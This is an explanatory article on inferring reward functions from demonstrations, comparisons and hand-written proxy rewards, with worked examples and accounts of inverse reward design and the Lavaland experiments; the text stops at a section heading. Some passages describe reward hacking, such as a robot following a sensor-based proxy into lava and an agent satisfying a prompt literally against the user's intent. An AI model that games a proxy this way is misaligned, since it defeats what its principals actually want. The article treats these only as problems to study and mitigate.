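# Inferring a Reward Function from a Few Demonstrations or Choices

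## How demonstrations and choices become evidence about a reward

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do or choose, and expressing it as a reward function. A reward function gives every possible course of events a number, which is higher when the person would like it better. An artificial agent can then plan or train to make that number large. Researchers turned to inference because people find reward functions hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example, because drivers balance several aims at once and would struggle to state exactly how they trade one off against another.

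The evidence about a reward is often very limited. For example, the owner of a household robot might guide its arm once across a cluttered table while it holds a cup of coffee. The cup stays upright, hits nothing and passes close to a laptop. This one demonstration does not show whether the owner is happy for coffee to pass near the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup level to steer around it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) opens with a similar case. The manufacturer cannot decide in advance how the robot should behave either, because households differ. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that picks up plates, whose proper speed and distance from obstacles vary from user to user.

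A language-model assistant has the same trouble with a new user, because it has to predict what the user will like from a few choices between pairs of answers. Predicting from average taste works badly when tastes conflict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if one user prefers formal answers and another prefers casual ones, a single reward fitted to both will score the two styles about equally and suit neither user. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested personal reward models on real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. With 12 choices from each new user, their model predicted 81% of that user's other choices, compared with 78% for a model with one shared reward for everybody. The gap is about as large as the variation between runs, so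 the 12 choices helped only slightly.

### The parts of the problem

The *principal* is the person or group whose wishes the agent should serve. At each moment the agent is in some *state*, a description of the situation, and takes an *action* that leads to a new state. For the robot, the state includes the angles of its joints and the positions of the objects on the table. For the assistant, the state is the conversation so far, and the action is the next piece of text. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one pass of the arm over the table or one complete answer. A *policy* is a rule that sets how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. *Policy optimisation* means finding a policy that earns high total reward, by planning or training. *Deployment* is the period when a trained agent is in use.

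Most work on robots builds the reward out of *features*, which are measured properties of a trajectory, and *weights*, which set how much each feature adds to the reward or takes from it:

R(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + … + wₖφₖ(τ)

Here τ is a trajectory, φ₁(τ) is the amount of feature 1 in it, and w₁ is the weight on that feature. If the weight is negative, more of the feature lowers the reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) described taxi routes around Pittsburgh by 22 such features, including miles of interstate, miles of local road and the number of hard left turns. Given these features, inferring the reward means estimating their 22 weights.

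Nobody has a comparable hand-made list for good prose, but a similar method can be used with language models. Xu and colleagues start from 4,096 numbers that a language model computes for each answer. They learn a small set of scoring directions shared by all users, then describe each user by weights on them.

The *true reward* is the function that captures what the principal wants. An agent optimises a *proxy reward*, an imperfect stand-in for it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for a reward that a designer writes by hand, which an agent can treat as further evidence about the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also applies it to a neural network that engineers fit to human choices. This wider sense is more useful for inference, because a reward that an agent has inferred is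 still a proxy.

### Why infer a reward and not copy the behaviour

An agent could imitate the principal directly, without inferring a reward, by learning which action the principal takes in each state. That may be enough for a robot that will only ever repeat one movement, but it leaves the agent with no action to copy in a state the examples never reached. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of an autonomous car whose owner demonstrates how to merge in front of a few other vehicles. In deployment, the car meets an aggressive driver, matches the demonstrations as closely as it can, and has an accident. A reward with weights on speed and on distance to other cars would still rank the car's possible actions, because the car can measure both features around an unfamiliar driver.

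Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward function is usually the most compact and transferable description of a task, and that an agent that has one can compute a new policy when the environment changes. Ziebart and colleagues relied on this transferability in their taxi study. They assumed that drivers' weights on road types and turns stay the same whatever the destination, fitted one set of weights to roughly 1,850 trips, and used it to predict the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its length with the route the driver took. A rule that always picks the fastest route reached 72%, so much of the drivers' behavior can be explained by a preference for the fastest route.

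Some tasks have no behaviour to copy. For example, people can recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot without being able to steer the robot through one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained the simulated robot to do a backflip without any demonstrations, using about an hour of human comparisons between short video clips.

A reward carries over to a new situation only if its weights are right for the features that matter there. The examples may not determine those weights, and whether they do depends on how the agent interprets the examples.

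### Demonstrations: the maximum-entropy model

A *demonstration* is a trajectory that the principal produces to show the agent what to do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns behaviour from a reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. This set is inconveniently large and always includes a reward of zero for everything, since all behaviour is then equally good. Requiring exact optimality can also exclude too many rewards, because people make mistakes, and a few imperfect demonstrations may fit no informative reward.

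Ziebart and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test of optimality with a probability. They began with the average features of the demonstrations, for instance so many miles of interstate per trip, and considered every probability distribution over trajectories that has the same averages. Many distributions qualify. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, on the ground that any other choice would favour some routes for reasons absent from the data. The result has a simple form:

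P(τ | w) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(w)

The numerator is the exponential of the trajectory's *return*, its total reward. Z(w) sums the same quantity over all the trajectories the principal could have produced, so that the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal return are equally likely under the model, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by about 2.72.

To fit the weights, a learner starts with a guess, computes the average features it implies, and compares them with the averages in the demonstrations. If the drivers used more interstate than the guess implies, the learner raises the weight on interstate. In a road network without randomness, this search cannot get stuck at weights that are only locally best, and it ends when the two sets of averages agree. Z is hard to compute directly because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart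 and colleagues avoid listing whole routes by passing backwards and then forwards over the states.

Ramachandran and Amir had earlier applied the exponential to single actions. In their model, the probability of an action rises with the total reward the principal can expect from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. This model can disagree with the maximum-entropy model. Suppose three routes between two towns have equal return, and one branches off at the first junction while the other two split later. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives one half to the route that branches off first and one quarter to each of the others, although the driver has no reason to prefer any of them. On the taxi data, the maximum-entropy model got 79% of route length correct, slightly better than the action model's 77%.

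The formula above is exact only when actions have predictable results. When they don't, the 2008 method uses the approximation that randomness barely affects behaviour. A later version, maximum *causal* entropy, lets each action depend only on what has happened up to that point, so the model does not treat a lucky outcome as something the principal chose. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described this version as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

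### Comparisons: the Bradley-Terry model

A *comparison* is the principal's choice of the better of two trajectories or responses. The standard likelihood for comparisons is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from pairwise preferences:

P(τ₁ over τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁)) / (exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂)))

Dividing through by the numerator shows that the chance depends only on the difference in reward, following an S-shaped logistic curve. With no difference the chance is 0.5. An advantage of 1 raises it to 0.73, an advantage of 2 to 0.88, and an advantage of 4 to 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their points.

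Predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change any prediction. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a reward model gives two answers to one question scores of 101 and 100, and two answers to another question scores of 1 and 0. Both rankings may be right, but the rejected answer that scored 100 isn't necessarily better than the chosen answer that scored 1.

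Comparisons are quick to give. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues watched clips of one or two seconds and usually answered in three to five seconds. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues note. The contractors made hundreds or thousands of choices per task, while a dozen choices from a new user give an assistant at most twelve bits.

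### The rationality parameter

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the two likelihoods are a single formula with different sets of options. In a comparison the principal chooses from two trajectories on a screen. In a demonstration the principal chooses, implicitly, from every trajectory that was possible. For a choice c from a set of options C, the probability is

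P(c | R, C) = exp(β·R(c)) / (sum of exp(β·R(c′)) over every option c′ in C)

The symbol β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0, the principal picks at random, so the choice carries no information. As β grows, the principal picks the better option more reliably. In the limit, each choice rules out every reward under which some other option was better. People who choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value are *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational.

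Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. The distribution with the greatest entropy under that assumption is exponential, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. This derivation explains why the formula is a reasonable default, though people also err in ways that no value of β reproduces.

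β multiplies the reward, so a principal with doubled weights and half the β would behave identically. Fixing the scale of the weights gives β a meaning of its own, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues do so by limiting the length of the weight vector to 1.

Treating a demonstration as a choice from a huge set explains why it tends to carry more information than a comparison. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid world with a rug and a goal. Both trajectories in their comparison end at the goal, so choosing the one that avoids the rug gives evidence only about the rug. Demonstrating the same path implies a preference for it over all the paths that never reach the goal, so it gives evidence about the goal too. However, the agent has to guess what the principal could have done, because the set of options is never observed, and a wrong guess may lead it to the wrong conclusion.

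### Bayes' rule over candidate rewards

The likelihoods run from a reward to a choice, and the agent needs to go the other way. It starts with a collection of candidate rewards and gives each one a *prior* probability, before it has seen any evidence. When the principal makes a choice, the agent multiplies each prior by the probability that the candidate gave to that choice, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The results are the *posterior* probabilities:

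P(R | choice) ∝ P(choice | R) × P(R)

The posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. Demonstrations and choices can both update the same belief. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues use a few demonstrations to form a rough initial belief, then refine it with choices. Multiplying the evidence together in this way assumes that each demonstration depends only on the reward, not on earlier demonstrations. This assumption is convenient but may not hold, because a thoughtful teacher might well vary a second demonstration on purpose to show something the first one missed.

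Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inference to inverse reinforcement learning because they thought a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single reward. In their four-state example, the expert's policy keeps visiting three of the states, and a high reward at any one of the three would explain this behavior. A method that returns one reward has to choose among these explanations, but a posterior can assign probability to all three.

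A prior can also encode ordinary knowledge about a task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that peaks at zero when most states probably matter little. When the task is to reach a goal, they suggest one that favours extreme values, because a few states should be worth a great deal and the rest almost nothing. With continuous weights there are infinitely many candidate rewards, so in practice an agent works with a large random sample drawn from the posterior.

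### A worked example with two routes

For example, a delivery robot can take either of two routes. Route 1 takes 3 units of time and crosses no grass, while Route 2 takes 1 unit of time and crosses 1 unit of grass. The robot considers two candidate rewards. Candidate A has a weight of −1 on time and 0 on grass, so it describes a principal who wants speed and does not care about the lawn. Candidate B has a weight of −1 on time and −4 on grass. β is 1.

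Under A, route 1 earns 3 × (−1) = −3 and route 2 earns −1, so route 2 is better by 2. Under B, route 1 still earns −3, but route 2 earns −1 − 4 = −5, so route 1 is better by 2. The Bradley-Terry formula turns those differences into probabilities.

| Candidate | Return of route 1 | Return of route 2 | Probability that the principal picks route 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (time −1, grass 0) | −3 | −1 | 0.12 |
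| B (time −1, grass −4) | −3 | −5 | 0.88 |

If both candidates have a prior of 0.5 and the principal picks route 1, the product for B is 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 and the product for A is 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives B a posterior probability of 0.88. If the principal picks route 1 again, the products are 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.774 for B and 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014 for A. B's posterior rises to 0.98, so two choices are enough to make it almost certain that this principal minds about grass.

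The update is easier to follow as odds, the ratio of B's probability to A's. Each choice of route 1 multiplies the odds by 0.88/0.12, which is e² or about 7.4, and each choice of route 2 divides them by the same number. So a principal who picks route 1 twice and then route 2 once leaves B at 0.88, the same as after a single choice of route 1. A low prior probability for B delays the conclusion but doesn't prevent it. If the robot had begun by giving B a probability of 0.1, the first choice of route 1 would have raised it to 0.45, the second to 0.86 and the third to 0.98.

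The assumed rationality has just as strong an effect. With β in the formula, each choice of route 1 multiplies the odds by e to the power 2β. A robot that assumes β = 2 is as sure after one choice as a robot that assumes β = 1 is after two, and at β = 0.5 the first choice raises the probability of B only to 0.73. By setting β beforehand, the designers therefore partly determine how much a robot learns from the same few choices.

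Now add candidate C, which describes a principal who likes long journeys, with +1 on time and 0 on grass. Under C, route 1 has a return of 3 and route 2 has a return of 1, so the probability of choosing route 1 is 0.88, the same as under B. No number of choices between these two routes can therefore distinguish B from C, but a demonstration can. Suppose the principal drives route 1 when a detour of 5 time units without grass is also available. The probability of that demonstration is 0.79 under B but only 0.12 under C, because a principal who likes long journeys would probably have taken the detour.

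### Adding lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who tests a robot on grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava in deployment. The two-route example shows how much we can learn about the reward from choices made where there is no lava. We can split candidate B into two versions with the same weights on time and grass. B₀ has a weight of 0 on lava, and B₁₀ has a weight of −10. We divide B's prior equally between them, so A starts at 0.5 and each version of B at 0.25.

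Neither route crosses lava, so B₀ and B₁₀ both give route 1 a return of −3 and route 2 a return of −5, and both predict route 1 with probability 0.88. After one choice of route 1, each has a posterior probability of 0.44. This rises to 0.49 after two choices and 0.50 after a thousand, when A's probability is effectively zero. The ratio between the probabilities of B₀ and B₁₀ stays as the prior set it, because every choice multiplies both by the same number. If the designer had thought lava-avoidance three times as likely as indifference at the start, the robot would still assign it three times the probability after a thousand choices.

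The Bradley-Terry probability depends on the weights only through the difference in features between the two options, so the weight of any feature on which the options agree drops out of the formula. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, note that when a kitchen robot asks its user to choose between two movements that agree on certain features, the answer gives no information about those features. In demonstrations too, if no trajectory open to the principal could have touched lava, the lava weight has no effect on any term in Z.

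A few examples can settle one question about the reward almost completely and give no evidence about another, and a single figure for the robot's confidence would hide this. After two choices, the robot is 98% sure that its principal minds about grass, but it considers B₀ and B₁₀ equally likely. Suppose it must choose between a clean route that takes 3 time units and a short cut that takes 1 but crosses a unit of lava. The short cut is better by 2 under B₀, and the clean route is better by 8 under B₁₀. If the principal makes that choice once and takes the clean route, the probability of B₁₀ rises from 0.49 to 0.89.

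## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

A reward written by hand scores every trajectory, even those with features the designer never considered. If the designer didn't think about lava, leaving it out of the formula has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so a robot that takes the formula literally will cross lava whenever that saves time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the robot should treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, just as it treats a demonstration or a choice. They named the problem *inverse reward design*. The robot has to infer the true reward from the written one, called the proxy reward, and the environment in which the designer tested it.

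In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a company that makes robots for tidying living rooms. The company fills a warehouse with mock rooms, and its engineers adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. The finished reward is good evidence about the trade-offs that came up in the warehouse but poor evidence about anything else, because the engineers had no reason to adjust a weight that never changed what the robot did.

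People interpret each other's words in a similar way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew on models of this inference, in which a listener compares what a speaker said with what they could have said. Their robot compares the reward the designer wrote with others the designer could have written.

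### The designer model

The method rests on one assumption about designers. A designer is more likely to write a given proxy if a robot that optimises it in the training environment would earn a high *true* reward there. As a formula:

P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the weights of the proxy, w is the weights of the true reward, and M is the training environment. φ̃ is the average features of the trajectories the robot produces in M when it optimises the proxy, so w·φ̃ is the true return of that behaviour. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written.

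This is the noisily rational choice model again, with proxies as the options. The robot inverts it with Bayes' rule:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The proxy's weights enter the right-hand side only through φ̃, the behaviour they produce in training. So if two proxies lead to the same behaviour in training, the robot arrives at the same posterior from either, whatever weight each gives to lava.

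The delivery robot example shows how the calculation works. The training environment contains the same two routes as before. Route 1 is slower but avoids the grass, and route 2 crosses it. Suppose the designer can write any of four proxies, each with a time weight of −1, a grass weight of 0 or −4, and a lava weight of 0 or −10. The designer writes −4 for grass and 0 for lava, because there is no lava on the site. For simplicity, assume that β is 1 and that the robot always takes the best route under its reward.

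The robot first works out which route each proxy would make it take. Both proxies with −4 on grass send it along route 1, and both with 0 on grass send it along route 2. It then calculates the probability of the written proxy under each candidate for the true reward. Under B₁₀, which penalises both grass and lava, route 1 is worth −3 and route 2 is worth −5. The exponential for the written proxy is e⁻³, or 0.050, and Z is 2e⁻³ + 2e⁻⁵, or 0.113, so the probability is 0.050/0.113, or 0.44. The calculation is the same for B₀, which penalises grass but not lava. Under A, which penalises neither, route 2 is worth −1, so Z rises to 0.835 and the probability falls to 0.06.

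| Candidate true reward | Prior | Probability of the written proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (grass 0, lava 0) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| B₀ (grass −4, lava 0) | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| B₁₀ (grass −4, lava −10) | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A literal reading would have given B₀ a probability of 1, since the designer wrote exactly those weights, but inverse reward design leaves B₀ and B₁₀ equally likely. In this small case, the written reward provides as much evidence as one choice of route 1 over route 2.

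### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

With four proxies and two routes, you can compute Z by hand in a few seconds. In realistic problems the weights are continuous, so Z is an integral over infinitely many proxies. For each proxy, the robot has to solve a planning problem to find how it would behave under that proxy. It also has to compute a separate Z for every candidate true reward.

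Inverse reward design can't leave out Z. Suppose a candidate reward adds 100 to the return of every trajectory. When β is 1, this makes its numerator larger by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so without Z it would get the highest posterior probability, even though adding a constant doesn't change which trajectories are better. Z grows by the same factor and cancels the advantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that adding a constant to any feature in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged.

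They tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sample. The robot draws N proxies at random, plans with each, and stores the features φ₁ to φ_N of the resulting behaviour. It then computes

Ẑ(w) = exp(β · w·φ_w) + exp(β · w·φ₁) + … + exp(β · w·φ_N)

The extra term uses φ_w, the features of the behaviour the robot would produce by optimising the candidate w itself. The researchers found that including it helped, probably because a random sample may contain no proxy that does well under w, which would make Ẑ too small and w look more probable than it should. One version of the paper prints this term as w·φ_w, without the exponential, which must be a misprint because every term in Z has the same form. The stored features do not depend on w, so the robot can reuse them for every candidate and needs only one further plan for each.

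The other approximation sums over trajectories and does away with the proxies altogether:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / (sum of exp(w·φ(τ)) over every trajectory τ)^β

This is the posterior that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning would give after β demonstrations with average features φ̃. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, then infers a reward as if the designer had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

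Under the maximum-entropy approximation, a written proxy can count as evidence against a candidate when it would not under the exact formula. Candidate C, for example, is the principal who likes long journeys. If the long detour without grass is available again, none of the designer's four proxies would send the robot on it, because all four penalise time. The exact formula therefore makes the written proxy as likely under C as under B. The maximum-entropy version includes the detour because the robot could have driven it. The proxy then counts as evidence against C, just as a real demonstration of route 1 would, even though the designer could not have asked for the detour.

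### The Lavaland experiments

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both approximations on small grid maps called Lavaland, where a robot moves one square at a time towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared how often a robot entered a lava square when it took the proxy literally and when it inferred a posterior, sampled rewards from it and planned for the worst one. This cautious planning mattered because, as Hadfield-Menell explained to AXRP, a robot that averages over the posterior gives lava its average value under the prior and may still drive through it.

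Two of the four versions gave the robot convenient features. In the side-effect version, it had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. Because no training map contained lava, the proxy's weight on lava was arbitrary, and the inferring robot treated it as arbitrary.

The two-sensor version modelled reward hacking. Each sensor classified squares as grass, dirt or target, and the two always agreed in training. A reward based only on sensor 1, only on sensor 2, or equally on both would therefore have produced the same behaviour there. On the test maps, sensor 1 identified lava as grass and sensor 2 identified it as the target. A literal robot whose proxy relied on sensor 2 would head for the lava if it was closer than the real target. The inferring robot treated both interpretations of the proxy as equally likely, so it went to the square that both sensors identified as the target.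 In both versions, the inferring robot entered lava less often than the literal robot.

The other two versions were harder because the robot had no lava indicator. Instead, it received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, the researchers took 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear reward directly to the 50 numbers. The inferring robot did about as well in this version as with the convenient features. Many sets of 50 weights fit the familiar terrains equally well but give lava different rewards, so a robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava.

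In the last version, the designer trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to the labels. Every robot did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had to give each lava square one of those three labels, and on a map with several lava squares there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as a target. If it did, the literal robot went to that square for the reward. The inferring robot had trouble because it was looking for a reward that was linear in the 50 numbers, but the behaviour it had to explain depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. It had to find weights that fitted the behaviour at all before it could work out how uncertain to be about them.

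These were toy problems, and no person wrote any of the rewards. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the two easier versions and fixed the intended values themselves in the two harder ones. One peer reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked to see the method used on a real problem with a reward from a human. Another asked how to choose the prior, which matters because the prior alone determines how bad lava might be.

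### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

A finished proxy only shows which behaviour the designer considers best in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an assistant that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She begins with a weight of −1 on price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a weight of −5 on layovers, and the assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. She stops there, forgetting about overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one. Inverse reward design treats her preference about overnight flights as unknown, but it can't be inferred from the proxy.

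The researchers solved this by breaking the design process into a series of questions. In each, Alice chooses from a small set of rewards, and the assistant updates its posterior with the same designer model. For example, it can offer her two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but if she chooses the reward that leads to the $8 flight, she shows that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight.

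The assistant can learn much more if the designer also compares inferior options. A designer who never makes mistakes and picks the best of 10 possible rewards can give only 10 different answers. With enough pairwise questions, the assistant can learn which of the 3,628,800 possible rankings is the designer's. Processing each answer also takes less computation, because Z is now a sum over only the few rewards on offer.

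Mindermann and colleagues also designed *feature queries*, in which the assistant fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the remaining one to three, perhaps with sliders. The designer then doesn't have to choose between two rewards that differ in twenty ways.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and in a simulated 10-by-10 grid called Chilly World, with 20 hot or cold objects that the robot should approach or avoid. A program played the designer and answered 20 questions per experiment. They measured performance in 100 new environments by *regret*, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour.

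At first, choosing from a large set worked best. But small, randomly chosen sets overtook full inverse reward design after as few as five questions, even though the researchers repeated the choice 20 times in the full version. Repeating the full choice mostly confirms which behaviour is best in training, while choosing from a small set requires comparing behaviours that are not the best. Selecting questions by how much information they were likely to yield reduced regret much further than selecting them at random.

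The simulated designer made errors at exactly the rate the inference assumed, which real designers won't do. Also, if the training environment contains no lava, no question about these rewards can reveal lava's weight. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and suggested choosing new environments to get around it.

### Writing one reward for each environment

Designers normally need one reward that works in all their test environments. A change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one room may spoil it in another, so they go back and forth. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people write a separate reward for each environment. A robot can't optimise five different rewards at once, but it can treat them as five observations of the same true reward. It multiplies their probabilities:

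P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

Suppose the delivery robot's designer adds a second environment, which offers the earlier choice between a clean route and a short cut across lava. The designer writes a proxy for this environment alone. It penalises lava and ignores grass, because there isn't any. With both proxies as evidence, the probability of B₁₀, the right reward, rises from 0.44 to 0.87, even though neither proxy is right about both terrains.

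Ratner and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Thirty of them adjusted sliders to set the weights for five grid maps, both separately and jointly. Another sixty did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person, with four weights to set. On average over the two studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. People also rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The inference might have caused some of the improvement, so the researchers applied the same inference to the jointly designed rewards. This improved them, but the separate rewards still did better.

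In further tests on grid maps, each with 20 people per set of maps, designing separately helped most when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. When every map contained all five, people had to set every weight each time and gained little. When a map contained only two, setting the weights was easy either way. The saving in time was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Over this wider range of problems, the average advantage shrank to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret.

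The harder maps were also more informative. On some maps, only a few slider settings produced the right path, and people took longer to find one. But a setting that worked on such a map was more likely to be close to the true reward, and regret in new environments was lower.

These results are better evidence than the Lavaland results that the designer model works with human input, though the task was easier than real reward design. The researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, so participants only had to find weights that produced it. An engineer usually has to decide what good behaviour is while writing the reward.

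### Finding environments where the proxy fails

Both extensions leave the choice of environments to the designer, who may not think of the revealing ones. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had the robot propose them instead. After each proxy, the robot updates its posterior and proposes the environment in which the designer's next proxy would most reduce its uncertainty. Their example was a simulated car merging into the left lane, with six features such as speed and distance to other cars.

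With simulated designers, this produced better rewards than testing at random or testing in the heaviest traffic. One of the most useful proposals was a road with only two other cars. A simple measure of difficulty rated it as easy, but the car crashed there. Fourteen robotics experts then designed rewards over four rounds, and the robot's proposals led to the fewest violations of seven checks for problems such as collisions and leaving the track. The experts could see failures that the checks missed, such as a car narrowly avoiding another.

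The designer can also add a feature partway through, and the robot then recomputes the posterior from all the earlier proxies with the new feature included. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, applied a similar idea after deployment. His robot collects the environments it encounters into batches, asks the designer to choose between rewards in each of them, and uses the resulting posterior as the prior for the next batch. In simulations on a 12-by-12 grid, it adapted quickly to features that had been absent at the start. In contrast, the robot from He and Dragan can propose only environments that the developers can simulate, so it would find the lava problem only if someone had put lava in the simulator. Liampas's robot can learn about lava once it has encountered some, but it has to behave safely until then.

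### What the designer model takes for granted

The robot has to know what the training environment was. If it wrongly believed that the lava shortcut was available in training, it would conclude that the designer had watched it drive through lava and been satisfied, and it would nearly rule out B₁₀. A company with a test warehouse can record what was in it, but published research suggests that people often don't keep such records. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined 10 papers on training cars by reinforcement learning, and only one fully specified its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

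The choice of test environments is also evidence about what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell pointed out on AXRP that designers pick these environments partly to communicate what they think is important, and the 2017 model leaves this out. A designer who fills half the rooms with vases probably cares about vases. By contrast, Marklund and colleagues assume in their theory of proxy rewards that, given the true reward, the proxy does not depend on the environment. Under this assumption, an agent would have no reason to trust the grass weight more than the lava weight.

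Another assumption is that the prior gives some probability to the true reward, or to something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a robot that receives terrain as red, green and blue values. Probably no linear combination of these values describes what the designer wants, in which case every linear candidate is wrong and more evidence can't correct that. In a test by Mindermann and colleagues, the true reward included hundreds of terms for combinations of features. An agent that allowed for such terms learned them, even though the rewards in its questions were all linear. An agent that assumed a linear true reward became just as certain but performed badly in new environments. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP about a related result from simulations of robots that decide whether to obey a person. Irrelevant features did little harm because the robots eventually learned to ignore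 them, but robots that lacked relevant features could end up "confidently wrong". Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few.

The model also treats the designer's errors as random and independent, which only partly matches how people write rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports that all eight teams that answered questions about their reward design had written a linear function and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This supports the idea that a proxy reflects behaviour in the training environment. But a designer who stops at the first acceptable result is not choosing among all possible proxies, and may make the same mistake every time. If a designer misjudges a trade-off in the same way in five environments, the robot still treats the five proxies as independent evidence. When each one multiplies the odds by 7.4,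 as in the two-route example, the five together multiply them by about 22,000.

### Few direct successors

Researchers have made little direct use of inverse reward design in 2025 and 2026. Most recent related work addresses other problems. *RDA* (2026) describes an agent that does the designer's job of writing a reward to match an instruction, rather than the inverse. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) is closer to active inverse reward design. It starts with all the linear weights that fit a task and uses the designer's preferences to eliminate those that conflict with them. Each answer rules out some weights completely, whereas the 2018 method only makes them less likely.

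Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent to do well under the worst reward that is correlated with the proxy. They measure the correlation only on the states and actions that a known reference policy visits. Where this policy never goes, the true reward could be anything, as in the lava problem. Inverse reward design gets its uncertainty from a model of how a person came to write the proxy. Liu and colleagues have no such model, and someone has to choose the strength of the correlation in advance.

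For language models, the closest parallel to a written reward is a prompt. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as a proxy that leaves out much of what the user intends, including requirements they took for granted and alternatives they had already rejected. An agent can satisfy such a prompt literally and still do something the user did not want. Hadfield-Menell made a similar point to AXRP five years earlier, saying that following an instruction well means working out which situations the speaker had in mind.

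Computing a posterior over what the user meant would be much harder than in Lavaland. The agent would need to know what situation the user was imagining, which nobody records, and estimate how it would have behaved under the other prompts the user could have written. Each of those estimates replaces one planning problem in Z, and for a long software task it could take as much computation as doing the task again.

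## What unlimited data would still leave undecided

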